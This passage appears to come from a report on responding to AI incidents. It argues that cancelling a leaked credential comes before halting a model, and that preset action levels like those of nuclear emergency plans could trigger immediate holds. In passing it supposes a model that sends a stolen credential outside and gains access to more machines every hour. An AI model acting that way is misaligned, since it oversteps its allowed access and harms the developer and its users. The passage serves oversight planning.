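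The comparison assumes that harm builds up evenly and that a hold prevents all further harm, but neither is quite true. If the model has already sent the credential to someone outside, stopping the model on Friday evening won't undo the leak, so the security team should cancel the credential first. If the harm is likely to accelerate, as it would with a model gaining access to more machines every hour, the first hours of a hold prevent more harm than the formula estimates.

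Nuclear plant operators don't have to estimate *p* during an emergency because they have action levels. Once a plant activates its plan for a radiological emergency, the NRC treats the probability of the event as 1 (*Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process*, 2026). An AI developer could use the balance point to choose which behaviours trigger an immediate hold, and include the stolen credential among them.
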